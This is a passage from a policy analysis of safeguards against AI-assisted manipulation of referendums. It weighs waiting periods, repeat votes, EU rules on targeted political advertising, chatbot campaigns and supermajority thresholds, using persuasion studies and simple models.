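In the first of their three experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after one month and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect of Lin and colleagues' chatbots in the US presidential election remained after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all participants again. Of the roughly 4,000 who had discussed policy questions, 2,782 rated the same statements again, most of them about ten months after first taking part.

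| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI effect barely was, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not for this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight. But people who had talked to AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to humans, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

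The effect on donations apparently didn't last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants got a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these later donations.

These figures also suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly. If 60% of the remaining effect faded every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months (0.4 to the tenth power), not 14%. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models, so this pattern is only a guess. But if it's roughly right, far more of the effect fades in the first month of a waiting period than in the tenth.

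But waiting lets the effects of good arguments fade along with those of deception. The canvassers and debaters, whose effects had nearly vanished, weren't necessarily manipulating anyone. After a long delay, a door-to-door campaign could have less remaining effect than a rival that used AI, although the AI's lead over humans also shrank, from 5.6 points to 1.5.

### What fading does to the result

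The emergency-powers proposal has 47% support without manipulation and 51.5% with manipulation that adds 4.5 points. If the effect on votes fades as the effect on attitudes does, and 40% of it remains after a month, the gain would shrink to 1.8 points. Support would then be 48.8%, and the proposal would fail. After ten months, with 14% of the effect left, support would be about 47.6%.

How much manipulation a wait can defeat depends on how close the honest result would have been. With *r* for the share of the effect that remains on voting day, the proposal passes if *s* + *rm* is above 50. The largest gain that the wait can defeat is therefore:

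*m* = (50 − *s*) ÷ *r*

| Honest support | Vote at once | After one month (*r* = 0.40) | After ten months (*r* = 0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 3 points | 7.5 points | 21 points |
| 49% | 1 point | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 49.5% | 0.5 points | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |

A proposal with 49.5% support without manipulation would still pass after a ten-month wait if manipulation had originally added 4.5 points. Waiting protects least in the closest votes, which also take the least manipulation to swing.

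All of this assumes that a chatbot's effect on votes fades like its effect on attitudes, and it may not. Suppose people vote Yes only when they rate the proposal above 50. If a chatbot moves them from 45 to 55, they vote Yes, but once 60% of the effect has faded they are back at 49 and vote No. If it moves them to 75 instead, the same proportional loss leaves them at 57, and they still vote Yes. The follow-ups report average ratings, so they can't show how many people had fallen back below the point where they would vote Yes.

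### If the campaign doesn't stop

Each of these follow-ups measured the remaining effect of a single experimental conversation on an issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average in the 2025 experiments, and the median in the 2026 experiments was 14 minutes. Nobody kept messaging the participants over the next ten months, whereas a campaign would. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

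Two simple assumptions give a range for the running example. If another round of conversations each month only restores what people have lost, manipulation adds 4.5 points every time the attacker tops it up. If instead each round adds a full 4.5 points to the 40% that remains from before, the total goes from 4.5 to 6.3 and then 7.0, and approaches a ceiling:

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 7.5 points

Either way, the attacker has more than the three points needed. Only opinion on voting day counts, so the attacker doesn't have to keep going all year, and one more round just before the vote would be enough.

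A delay helps most against a trick that works only once. A fake recording loses much of its force after people learn it's fake, and an influence operation that spent its whole budget in one month can't repeat itself in the next. A delay helps least against a company whose assistant people already consult every week, because the company can keep influencing them throughout the delay at no extra cost, even if each conversation has only a small effect.

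For everyone else, a waiting period raises the price of manipulation. An attacker who had paid to win 300,000 votes would have to pay nearly as much again to win most of them back ten months later. That might deter a small movement but would be unlikely to deter a government or a large foreign state.

### Silence before the vote

Slovakia bans campaigning for the last 48 hours before an election. During that period in September 2023, a fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka and a journalist spread on social media. Both said it was fake, but the ban limited how politicians and the media could respond. Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with about 18% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's Smer with about 23%. Nobody measured how many voters heard the recording, believed it and changed their vote, so the result can't be attributed to it.

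Campaign silence is supposed to give people time to think calmly and to prevent last-minute smears. In practice it restrains identifiable parties and broadcasters, who can be fined, much more than anonymous accounts. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law under which a newspaper editor faced prosecution for an election-day editorial. The law was meant to protect voters from last-minute accusations, but the Court noted that anyone could still make one the day before, and the law then made it a crime to answer it on election day.

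Two days is also too short for persuasion to fade much. If the effect falls to 40% of its original size over a month at a steady rate, about 94% of it is left after two days, and the 4.5-point gain becomes 4.2. The effect may fade more than this if people forget fastest at the start, but no one seems to have measured that. A month of silence would cut the gain to below three points, but it would also stop honest campaigners while foreign accounts carried on.

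A better version would ban new campaign material during the silence period but let people answer false claims about themselves and let the media report those answers. Someone would have to rule quickly on what counts as an answer, because campaigns would otherwise pass off their final advertisements as answers.

A minimum campaign length gives opponents time to find out what the proposal means, raise money and catch false claims. It doesn't make persuasion fade, because both sides campaign until the end. Qatar's 2024 referendum and Hungary's Voks 2025 consultation each took only a few weeks, which left opponents little time to prepare and check claims. The other safeguards need time as well. Organisers can't send invitations, draw a citizens' assembly, hold four weekends of meetings and circulate its statement in three weeks, and even Australia's two months would be tight.

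### Delaying the effect

If a vote is final, a delay before it takes effect doesn't let voters change their ballots. The delay's main use is to give investigators time to look for manipulation before anyone can use the powers the vote grants. This is especially valuable for emergency powers, because a court that annuls a referendum a month after the powers begin has to enforce its ruling against a government that already holds them.

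A long enough delay can also give people less reason to cheat. Under the 27th Amendment to the United States Constitution, a law changing the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election of representatives, so the members who vote for a raise may no longer be in office when it starts. Similarly, a proposal to extend emergency powers could take effect only from the next parliament, so the government campaigning for it would have to consider that its opponents might use those powers.

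This wouldn't deter a party that is confident of winning the next election, or a foreign state that just wants the country to have a bad constitution. It also works only if the delay ends with some way to reopen the decision, such as an investigation, a court or a second vote. Otherwise, people have to live with what they approved even if they have all changed their minds.

### The arithmetic of two votes

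A rule that a proposal must pass twice seems to offer strong protection, because something that has a 60% chance of passing once should pass twice only 36% of the time. That is true only if the two votes are independent. In general, when the chance of passing is *p* each time, the chance of passing both is:

P(both pass) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two outcomes. The formula reduces to *p*² when the votes are independent (*ρ* = 0) and to *p* when they always go the same way (*ρ* = 1), in which case the extra vote has no effect. With *p* = 0.6 and *ρ* = 0.8, the chance of passing both votes is 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.24, or about 0.55.

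At that correlation, the confirming vote stops only about 8% of the proposals that passed the first vote.

Nobody has good data on real correlations, but they are probably high, because much the same people vote on the same text after reading the same newspapers. An attacker who can repeat the campaign raises *ρ* further. Simply holding a second vote therefore gives little protection, and a designer has to give that vote a real chance of turning out differently.

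Fading is one way this can happen. The formula uses the same *p* for both votes, but *p* is lower at the second if manipulated opinion has faded by then. A proposal can't be more likely to pass both votes than to pass the second, so if a year's wait has cut its chance of passing the second to 20%, a false approval gets through at most 20% of the time, however lopsided the first result was. The interval could also include safeguards that the first campaign lacked, such as an official debate, a deliberative poll or an inquiry into fake accounts. The wait helps much less if the government reruns the same three-week campaign a year later.

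### An election in between

Sweden amends its constitution by two parliamentary votes on identical wording, with a general election between them. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* gives the purpose as protecting democracy, with time for reflection and for thinking through the consequences. (The Riksdag is the Swedish parliament.)

In a recent case close to the running example, Sweden's parliament voted twice on constitutional amendments on war and severe crises. The amendments allow parliament, by a qualified majority, to give the government special powers to issue regulations in a serious peacetime crisis. The first vote was in December 2025 and the second was on 11 November 2026 (Riksdag, *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)*, 2026), so Swedes had about eleven months and an election campaign in which to object.

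The interval between votes can be much shorter. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) reports that on the same day in November, members gave final approval to a proposal they had first passed on 20 May, less than six months earlier. The proposal made abortion a constitutional right, allowed the state to withdraw citizenship from some dual nationals, and allowed new limits on freedom of association for criminal groups. Entrevue's *Sweden* (2026) gives the result as 292 to 51.

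If an election falls between the two votes, an attacker has to persuade people that an unfamiliar amendment is harmless and also keep its opponents from winning enough seats to block it. The second task may be harder, since Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved opinions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris much less than opinions about psychedelic drugs. This protection may be weaker outside the United States, since the chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland.

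Its weakness is that hardly anyone votes in a general election on the basis of a constitutional amendment; people choose a party for its policies on tax, crime or hospitals. A voter who favoured the abortion clause and opposed the citizenship clause also had to accept or reject them together. When the large parties all support an amendment, as the November result suggests they did, almost any election outcome leads to the same second vote, and *ρ* is close to 1.

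Sweden lets voters decide more directly, through a referendum on a pending amendment, if a third of the Riksdag's members (117) vote for one. In October 2025 the Sweden Democrats requested a referendum on a proposal to make the constitution harder to amend by raising the approval threshold in the second vote, but only 70 members supported the request (Riksdag, 2025).

It would also generally require the first vote to come at least four months before election day, according to the Riksdag. The vote of 20 May 2026 would have missed that deadline by a week, because the election was on 13 September. Four months gives journalists and opponents a better chance of making the amendment an election issue. The change is modest, and probably more useful against a hidden clause than against a persuasive chatbot.

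In Luxembourg, a second vote can take place without an election in between. *Luxembourg officially enshrines abortion rights in constitution* (Thill, 2026) reports that in June 2026 members of parliament confirmed, by 51 votes to six, a decision they had made earlier in the year. This kind of pause gives legislators time to notice a drafting mistake or a false claim. But because the same people vote both times, only a scandal or a very good new argument would change the outcome.

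### Voting until the answer is yes

Denmark and Ireland held their best-known second votes after voters had said No, all of them on European Union treaties:

| Treaty | First vote | Second vote | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht (Denmark) | June 1992: 49.3% Yes | May 1993: 56.7% Yes | Four exemptions, including from the single currency and joint defence |
| Nice (Ireland) | June 2001: 46.1% Yes | October 2002: 62.9% Yes | Assurances on neutrality and a constitutional bar on joining a common EU defence |
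| Lisbon (Ireland) | June 2008: 46.6% Yes | October 2009: 67.1% Yes | Guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion, and a promise that Ireland would keep its EU commissioner |

Critics complained that governments were making people vote until they gave the right answer. The second Danish vote is the easiest to defend, because the exemptions gave voters a noticeably different deal to judge. The Lisbon treaty's text stayed the same, and a severe banking crisis between the votes may have changed more minds than the guarantees did.

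Between the two Nice referendums, the number of Yes votes doubled from about 453,000 to 906,000, while the number of No votes hardly changed, from about 529,000 to 535,000. Turnout rose from 35% to almost 50%. Some people surely switched sides, but the totals fit a campaign that won mainly by getting more Yes supporters to vote. An AI system that is good at prompting people to act could do the same for a manipulated proposal without persuading any opponents.

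None of the three governments would have held another vote if the first answer had been Yes. This matters because a repeat after a No has the opposite effect to a rule that a proposal must pass twice. If a second attempt is always available, the proposal needs to win only once, and its chance of doing so is 2*p* minus the chance of passing both. With *p* = 0.6:

| Rule | Chance of approval at *ρ* = 0 | Chance of approval at *ρ* = 0.8 |
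|---|---|---|
| One vote decides | 60% | 60% |
| Must pass twice | 36% | 55% |
| May try again after a No | 84% | 65% |

A government that decides when votes are held can treat a narrow win as final but respond to a narrow loss by announcing new assurances and holding another vote. The law should therefore specify in advance when a second vote can happen.

A repeat vote after a No could reasonably require that the proposal has changed in substance and that a minimum time has passed. An independent body would have to judge the change, because a government could otherwise make a trivial edit and call the proposal new. Opponents need a corresponding right to request a second vote after a narrow Yes, perhaps by petition, if evidence of manipulation appears. Both rights could be limited to one use. Otherwise a country might vote on the same question for years, with turnout falling each time and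 organised groups gaining influence.

### What delay costs

The usual objection to delay is that it favours the existing law. This is true of a two-vote rule, which gives opponents two chances to defeat a proposal. If an amendment has a 90% chance of winning each vote, requiring two votes raises the risk of rejection from 10% to 19% at *ρ* = 0, or to about 12% at *ρ* = 0.8.

A single vote after a waiting period is fairer in this respect, because the effect of manipulation against a proposal fades too. If a proposal would have 53% support without manipulation and an attacker takes away 4.5 points, it fails with 48.5%. A month later, with 40% of that loss remaining, it would pass with 51.2%.

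Keeping the existing law isn't neutral either if that law came from a manipulated vote. Once a false approval has put emergency powers into the constitution, people who want to remove them also have to win two votes, perhaps years apart. A country could require a second vote to add government powers but only one to remove them. Many amendments are hard to classify this way because they give something to one group and take it from another, but it's usually clear whether an amendment adds or removes emergency powers.

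Delay also makes campaigning more expensive. A volunteer No campaign can manage six weeks of leaflets and meetings, but might not last eleven months against a government with ministers on television every evening. AI reduces this disadvantage by writing leaflets and answering questions cheaply, but the campaign would still have to pay for airtime. Equal public funding for both sides, released in instalments so that some is left for the final weeks, would help more. Without it, one side's persuasion could fade during a long waiting period while the other side keeps renewing its own.

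Some decisions can't wait. Finland's parliament normally leaves a constitutional amendment until after the next election, but it can skip the wait by declaring the matter urgent with five-sixths of the votes cast. Any exception like this gives an attacker a reason to make a decision seem urgent. A fake recording of generals planning a coup could persuade legislators there's no time for a second vote, and they may not learn it was fake until the amendment is in force.

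Parliament can respond to an emergency with temporary powers while a permanent amendment goes through the full waiting period and both votes. If a flood requires sixty days of emergency powers, parliament can grant them for that flood only, with an end date that no minister can extend. A government that says the permanent amendment is also urgent should have to explain what the temporary powers don't let it do.

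## Does restricting targeted messages protect a vote?

A waiting period relies on the effects of campaign messages fading. Lawmakers can also restrict the messages themselves. The European Union has done this for microtargeting, which means choosing or writing political messages for particular people using data about them.

### From data to a tailored message

A campaign that targets its messages first needs data about voters. The data can include what people say about themselves, what they do online, and what software guesses about them, such as their religion, from the pages they visit. The campaign can then choose an audience itself, such as homeowners over sixty who live near a river, or let a platform's delivery algorithm find people who are likely to respond. If the algorithm chooses, even the campaign may not know who saw the advert. Finally, the campaign writes a version of the message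 for each audience. In a campaign for longer emergency powers, the homeowners might read about flood defences while shopkeepers read about looting.

Generative AI makes writing messages almost free, so a campaign can produce a version for every voter instead of a few for large groups. It can also help with the data. The title of *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) suggests that people may reveal their politics without stating them. A chatbot can carry out all three steps at once, because it collects information about a voter during the conversation and uses it to adjust its next reply.

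### How much does tailoring add?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation in experiments with 19 models. In the simplest, they gave the model each participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In another, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age and party. In the third, a second model used all this data to choose the most persuasive reply. Together, these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasion effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added about 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

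Other research appears to contradict this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and cites Salvi and colleagues (2025) for an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. An increase in odds is easy to misread as an equal increase in probability. If the chance of persuading someone started at 50%, 81.2% higher odds would raise it to about 64%.

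The comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. *Successive Training Stages* compares the personalised AI with a persuader that had no personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), apparently referring to the same experiment, reports that GPT-4 with demographic data beat human debaters. If the opponents were human, the 81.2% figure combines the benefit of tailoring with AI's general advantage over people. *Sensed but Not Told* also notes that other large studies found little gain over a strong generic prompt, so there is no consensus.

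Conversation itself may be another reason for the small gains. A voter who tells a chatbot that she worries about governments keeping emergency powers will get an answer about that worry, even if the chatbot has no data about her. A leaflet can't do this, which may be why messages tailored to people's personalities or values can be more persuasive than generic ones.

The 0.43 points are about 5% of the average persuasion effect of 9.4. If the effect on votes shrank by the same proportion, removing personal data would reduce a 4.5-point manipulation to about 4.3 points, and a proposal with 47% honest support would still pass.

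But these experiments tested only tailored arguments on people who had already agreed to take part, so they didn't measure the benefit of choosing whom to approach, which may be much larger. If an attacker needs 300,000 extra votes and conversations produce a net gain of 15 votes per hundred people, the attacker needs two million conversations. If the attacker can use data to find undecided voters among whom the gain is 30 per hundred, one million are enough. Since finding willing listeners is the attacker's main difficulty, a limit on data could be worth having even if tailored wording hardly matters.

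### Whispering and speaking aloud

Economists and computer scientists have used theoretical models to study how much a sender gains by telling voters different things in private, mostly within a framework called Bayesian persuasion. The sender knows the facts and commits to a rule for turning them into messages. Voters know the rule, update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and vote for whichever option then looks better to them.

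Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, apply this to a platform that wants one side to win. Suppose the platform wants Yes to win, and Yes and No are equally likely to be the better choice for everyone. Each voter has private information that is right 55% of the time, so without the platform a large electorate would almost certainly choose correctly.

The platform uses the following rule. If Yes is better, it tells everyone so. If No is better, it tells each voter the truth with a probability of 30% and otherwise claims that Yes is better, drawing separately for each voter. A voter whose own information favoured No, but who hears that Yes is better, calculates the chance that Yes really is better as:

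0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55) ≈ 0.54

She therefore votes Yes, even though she knows how the platform chooses its messages. When No is better and messages are private, about 70% of voters receive the false message, so Yes wins a large election almost every time. If the platform had to draw one message and show it to everybody, the whole electorate would learn the truth 30% of the time, and in those cases the proposal would fail.

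Well-informed voters are harder to move, which limits the platform's power. Near that limit, its best method is to send messages just strong enough that people vote No only when both their own information and the message favour No. If the information and the message are each right with probability *q*, a share *q*² of voters vote No when No is better. No then wins if *q*² is above one half, or *q* is above about 71%. Above that level, no messaging scheme of this kind can overturn the vote.

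A platform that also knows which way each voter leans can do slightly better. It leaves alone the people who lean towards Yes and concentrates on the rest. When No is better, Yes then gets a share of 2(1 − *q*), which is at least 50% if *q* is 75% or lower. Personal data therefore raises the limit on *q* from 71% to 75%, but the basic scheme needs no personal data. A law that banned profiling but allowed private messages would leave most of the platform's power in place.

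*Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) shows that a computer can find the best scheme for private messages in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. Under the usual assumptions of computer science, no efficient method for public messages can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible result in every case. A public message has to work on many different people at once, and an argument that wins over one group may lose another.

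This difficulty doesn't make public messages safe. In an example by Castiglioni and colleagues, recast here as a referendum, a proposal will benefit only one of three equally large regions, and only the government knows which. Yes is worth +1 to the region that benefits and −1 to each of the others, while No is worth −¼ to everyone. Without more information, each voter's expected value from Yes is −⅓, so everyone votes No. If the government reveals which region benefits, the other two still vote No.

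Instead, the government publicly names one region that will not benefit. The other two each have an even chance of benefiting, so Yes is worth 0 to them, which is better than −¼. Both vote Yes, so the proposal always passes. The government has not lied, but two of the three regions would have refused if they had known everything it knew. A public message could never guarantee victory like this in the model by Gradwohl and colleagues, because all voters in that model have the same interests.

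Both models leave out most of a real campaign, including arguments for the other side and voters comparing messages with their neighbours. Real voters also don't know the sender's rule or calculate probabilities exactly, which could make them easier to deceive, or harder to reach if they ignore the messages. Nobody can measure whether an electorate is "71% accurate", so a government could not use the limit as a target. Still, the models give a reason to care about whether messages are private, as well as about the data used to target them.

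### Messages that opponents can answer

In the three-region example, an opponent who knew the truth could defeat the government by announcing which region would benefit. The main civic argument for public messages is that they allow this kind of correction. Opponents and journalists can check a claim that everyone sees, and voters can discuss it.

Private messages also make it easier to promise incompatible things to different groups. The Yes campaign could tell farmers that the government will never use emergency powers to take over their land, and tell homeowners downstream that the army will be able to divert a flood onto the farmers' fields. If the campaign put either promise on a billboard, it would lose votes in the other group.

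Publishing targeted messages doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer them. If a campaign generates a separate text for each of three million voters, no volunteer can read them all. Software could help find contradictions between them. Opponents also need a way to reach the people who saw the original claim. An archive of adverts is most useful if it shows which audience received each version and appears while there is still time to reply.

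### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) limits targeting and requires certain information to be published. It explicitly covers referendums at every level, so it applies to a member state's vote on a constitutional amendment. Political advertising includes messages from parties, campaign organisations and members of governments, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also includes other messages that are "liable and designed" to influence a vote. Official information is exempt only if it isn't designed to influence the result, which matters when a government campaigns for its own proposal.

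Online targeting with personal data is legal only under three conditions:

- The organisation using the data collected it from the person concerned.
- That person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting involves no profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs.

The ban on profiling covers guesses, even wrong ones, so a campaign can't avoid it by inferring someone's religion from their reading habits. People who refuse consent must still be able to use the service without political advertising. Parties can send ordinary newsletters to members and subscribers.

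Each advert must carry a label showing its sponsor, the vote it concerns and whether it was targeted. A further notice gives details such as the money spent. For targeted online adverts, the public must also be able to see the groups chosen, the kinds of data used and whether an AI system was used. The regulation provides for a public archive of online political adverts across the EU. In the last month before a vote, most publishers must deal with complaints that contain enough information within 48 hours, while smaller firms need only make their best efforts to do so.

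In the last three months before a referendum, advertising firms may serve only sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents who can vote, or EU organisations without foreign owners or controllers. If a government announces the referendum three weeks ahead, the restriction lasts only three weeks. Firms don't have to investigate every declaration, but they must ask for a correction if one is obviously wrong.

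Fines for breaking the rules on labels, foreign sponsors and record-keeping can reach 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. EU data protection law sets the limits on fines for breaking the targeting rules. A percentage fine could be expensive for a large platform, but it would do little to deter a shell company with almost no income.

The regulation doesn't control what adverts claim. A false advert with an accurate label can comply with it, so other laws have to deal with the falsehood. The regulation's preamble suggests limiting advertisers to combinations of up to five categories of data, but even this allows narrow targeting. Six age bands, two sexes, twenty regions, five levels of education and five interests make 6,000 possible groups, which would average fewer than 1,700 people each in an electorate of ten million.

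### What happened when the platforms withdrew

The rules applied in full from 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* reports that the Commission's guidance appeared only two days earlier. Meta had already suspended political, electoral and social-issue advertising in the EU on 6 October. Google also stopped serving political adverts there, including on YouTube. The regulation didn't require either company to stop running these adverts, but stopping spared them from having to check sponsors, labels and consent.

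Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was an early test of what would replace those adverts. *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (Civil Liberties Union for Europe, 2026) reports that political influence moved during the campaign to undeclared adverts, fake accounts, paid influencers and pages posing as local news. AI-generated attack videos had become routine.

One group, Nemzeti Ellenállás Mozgalom, launched 183 political adverts on Meta's platforms after the suspension, at an estimated cost of at least €200,000. Meta later classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences. The group resubmitted some of the rejected adverts with small changes. Meta removed individual adverts but took no effective action against the advertiser, so each new attempt could still get through.

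A fake profile created thirteen days before Hungary's election used a photograph of a Russian businessman. It placed at least 34 adverts for about €5,000, and at least 6.8 million users reportedly saw them before Meta removed many of them. The country has fewer than ten million people, so that figure may count views instead of people. Other pages used opposition-style branding and AI videos to promote small parties' candidates against the main opposition party's candidate. The small parties denied any connection. Splitting the opposition would matter less in a Yes or No vote, but a government could similarly create a fake No campaign to make its opponents look extreme.

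The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group that relied largely on Hungarian press investigations, says the withdrawal did not reduce attempts to influence voters online. Its cases can't establish that, because it has no totals from before and after the withdrawal, but they do show that a determined advertiser could get round the ban cheaply. Hungary also had no working authority to enforce the regulation during the campaign, so the election tested the platforms' withdrawal more than the law.

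The withdrawal made the remaining adverts harder to study. Google's public archive leaves out adverts that broke its ban, so researchers can rarely reconstruct what voters saw. They found little evidence of evasion on YouTube, but couldn't tell whether little had occurred. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe wants the EU's archive to include adverts that platforms remove or reclassify. This would be useful because investigators need to see those adverts most.

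### When the advert is a conversation

The European Union wrote its definition broadly enough to cover messages sent "by any means", but it had adverts with a sponsor and a publisher mainly in mind. Whether a chatbot falls under the rules seems to depend on who runs it and who pays. If a campaign hires a firm to run a persuasive chatbot, the firm is probably providing a political advertising service. If the campaign runs the chatbot itself, the preamble treats this as in-house activity, to which only the chapter on targeting applies. The following table gives one reading of the text, which a court might not share:

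| Who runs the chatbot | Labels | Targeting rules | Limit on foreign sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm hired by a campaign | Probably | Arguably | Probably |
| The campaign itself | Probably not | Arguably | Probably not |
| A foreign state itself | Probably not | Arguably, but hard to enforce | Probably not |
| An AI company whose assistant has an unintended slant | No | No | No |

A chatbot that gives each person a different case is arguably targeting them under the regulation, which defines targeting as using personal data to address an advert only to certain people, or to exclude them. A campaign could say that the chatbot targets nobody because it answers anyone who opens it, while a regulator could say that every reply is an advert for one person.

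A company that deliberately slanted its general-purpose assistant might also fall under the targeting chapter, but someone would have to prove intent. The regulation exempts purely ancillary suppliers, such as providers of computer services, if they have no direct influence on an advert's content. An AI company that supplied a campaign's chatbot might claim this exemption, although its model would write the chatbot's messages.

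Extending the consent rule to chatbots wouldn't solve the problem. If a voter mentions her religion while asking about the amendment, a chatbot that ignores it may fail to answer her question. Personalisation also added less than half a point on average, so a chatbot without personal data would still be nearly as persuasive.

A better rule would make the chatbot's claims public while leaving the conversations private. It could require each campaign to publish its chatbot's instructions and a list of the factual claims the chatbot may make. The chatbot could choose which claims to use and explain them in different words, but couldn't invent a new promise for farmers. Opponents would know what they had to answer. Testers could pose as different voters to check that the chatbot kept to its list. A foreign state running its own model would ignore the rule, so it would mainly restrain domestic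 campaigns and the companies that supply them.

### Free speech and cheap reach

Restrictions on political advertising can also affect people who aren't trying to manipulate anyone. The Wikipedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* reports warnings that the EU's rules could discourage speech about abortion or domestic violence while legislators are considering those subjects. The regulation exempts unpaid personal opinions and editorial content, which answers part of the objection. But a women's shelter that pays to promote a post about a proposed amendment may become a political advertiser, with paperwork it has no staff to handle. Since Meta and Google withdrew, it can't buy that advert from them.

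Restricting targeted adverts hurts small campaigns most, because they lose a cheap way to reach voters. Suppose a No campaign wants to reach a language minority of 200,000 people in an electorate of ten million, and adverts cost €5 per thousand views. Showing each member of the minority one advert costs €1,000. If the campaign can't target them and has to advertise to everyone, it costs €50,000. The government already has plenty of airtime and can manage without targeted adverts. A strict limit could therefore make a false approval more likely if it prevents people who would have exposed a bad proposal from reaching voters.

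The EU acknowledges in the preamble to its law that targeting can help inform citizens. A referendum law could let campaigns choose audiences by region and language but ban finer profiling, which would still give small groups most of the savings from targeting. It could also require platforms to sell this advertising to both sides on equal terms during the campaign, so that a company's withdrawal doesn't determine who can be heard. Every version of an ad would go into a public archive as soon as it appeared, so the farmers could read what the campaign had promised the homeowners.

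## Do supermajorities and double majorities stop a manipulated approval?

Limits on campaign messages are meant to reduce *m*, the change that manipulation makes to the Yes share. A supermajority rule instead raises *t*, the share of the votes a proposal needs to pass.

With 47% honest support and a manipulation that adds 4.5 points, the emergency-powers proposal reaches 51.5%. That is 8.5 points short of a 60% threshold, which British Columbia used for its 2005 referendum on electoral reform. Under this threshold, the attacker has to gain 13 points instead of three. If conversations win a net 15 votes per hundred voters reached, the attacker has to reach 13 ÷ 15, or about 87%, of the electorate, compared with the 30% reached in the running example.

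Chen and colleagues estimate that the price in an electorate of ten million rises from at least $14 million to at least $62 million. A foreign state could still pay that, but it would struggle to find 8.7 million people willing to talk to its chatbot. Keeping opponents at home also becomes much harder, because the share of No voters who have to stay away rises from about one in nine to about two in five.

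The same rule makes it easier to block a popular proposal. The next table compares an attacker trying to pass a proposal that has 47% honest support with one trying to defeat a proposal that has 65% honest support. The reach figures again assume a net 15 votes per hundred voters reached.

| Threshold | Gain needed to pass the 47% proposal | Loss needed to block the 65% proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 points (20% reach) | 15 points (100% reach) |
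| 55% | 8 points (53% reach) | 10 points (67% reach) |
| 60% | 13 points (87% reach) | 5 points (33% reach) |
| Two-thirds | 20 points (impossible) | None; it fails anyway |

Each percentage point added to the approval threshold means that an attacker seeking a false approval needs one more point of the vote, while an attacker seeking a false rejection needs one point less. A supermajority therefore makes sense only where a false approval would do more harm than a false rejection.

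Moldova's October 2024 vote on putting European Union membership into its constitution shows why the second attacker matters. The authorities accused Russian-backed networks of paying people to vote No, and Yes won with about 50.4%. Under a 60% rule, the No side would have won easily. Such a rule can also defeat popular proposals without any manipulation. Egger and Magni-Berton (2026) write in *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026* that 57% of Florida voters backed an abortion-rights amendment in 2024, which fell short of the state's 60% threshold.

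A government that dominates the campaign may meet any threshold. The 90.6% approval in Qatar's 2024 referendum would have satisfied even a three-quarters requirement.

### When the persuader controls the evidence

These calculations assume that the attacker uses the same methods whatever the threshold. A government that decides what evidence voters see might choose different evidence if it had to convince more of them. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in a paper also called *Persuading Voters*, model a politician who wants a proposal approved and chooses a public test of it, such as a pilot scheme. Everyone sees the result and then votes.

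Their first example works like the three-region referendum, in which the government wins by naming one region that will not benefit. If the proposal passes, one of three voters, each equally likely, gains 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each. If it is rejected, everyone gets 0. Without a test, all three expect a loss and vote No.

Suppose a proposal would give one of three voters a gain of 1.1 and the other two a loss of 1 each, and a test identifies only one of the losers. The remaining two voters each expect (1.1 − 1) ÷ 2 = +0.05, so they vote Yes and the proposal always passes by majority. Averaged over the three possible winners, each voter ends up 0.3 worse off than if the proposal had been rejected. Requiring all three votes would have prevented this, because the payoffs always add up to −0.9 and no evidence can make all three voters expect a gain.

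Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority, this kind of influence never leaves a majority better off than voting without the test. If most voters gained, the politician would have revealed more than necessary and could have won more often with a vaguer test. Most voters can end up worse off even if everyone would agree once they knew the facts. Under unanimity nobody is worse off, because the politician has to satisfy every voter.

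A supermajority can also improve the evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that longer emergency powers would work well, and everyone wants them only if they do. Voters differ in how sure they need to be. The voter who completes a simple majority needs to be 50% sure, and the voter who completes a 60% majority needs to be 75% sure. The government designs a trial that the powers always pass if they work, and sometimes pass if they don't. With *x* for the chance of passing when they don't work, the voter who completes a simple majority agrees as long as:

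0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70*x*) ≥ 0.50

The government can set *x* as high as 43%. To satisfy the voter who needs 75%, it has to cut *x* to 14%. The overall chance of approving powers that don't work then falls from 30% to 10%, while powers that do work still pass every time.

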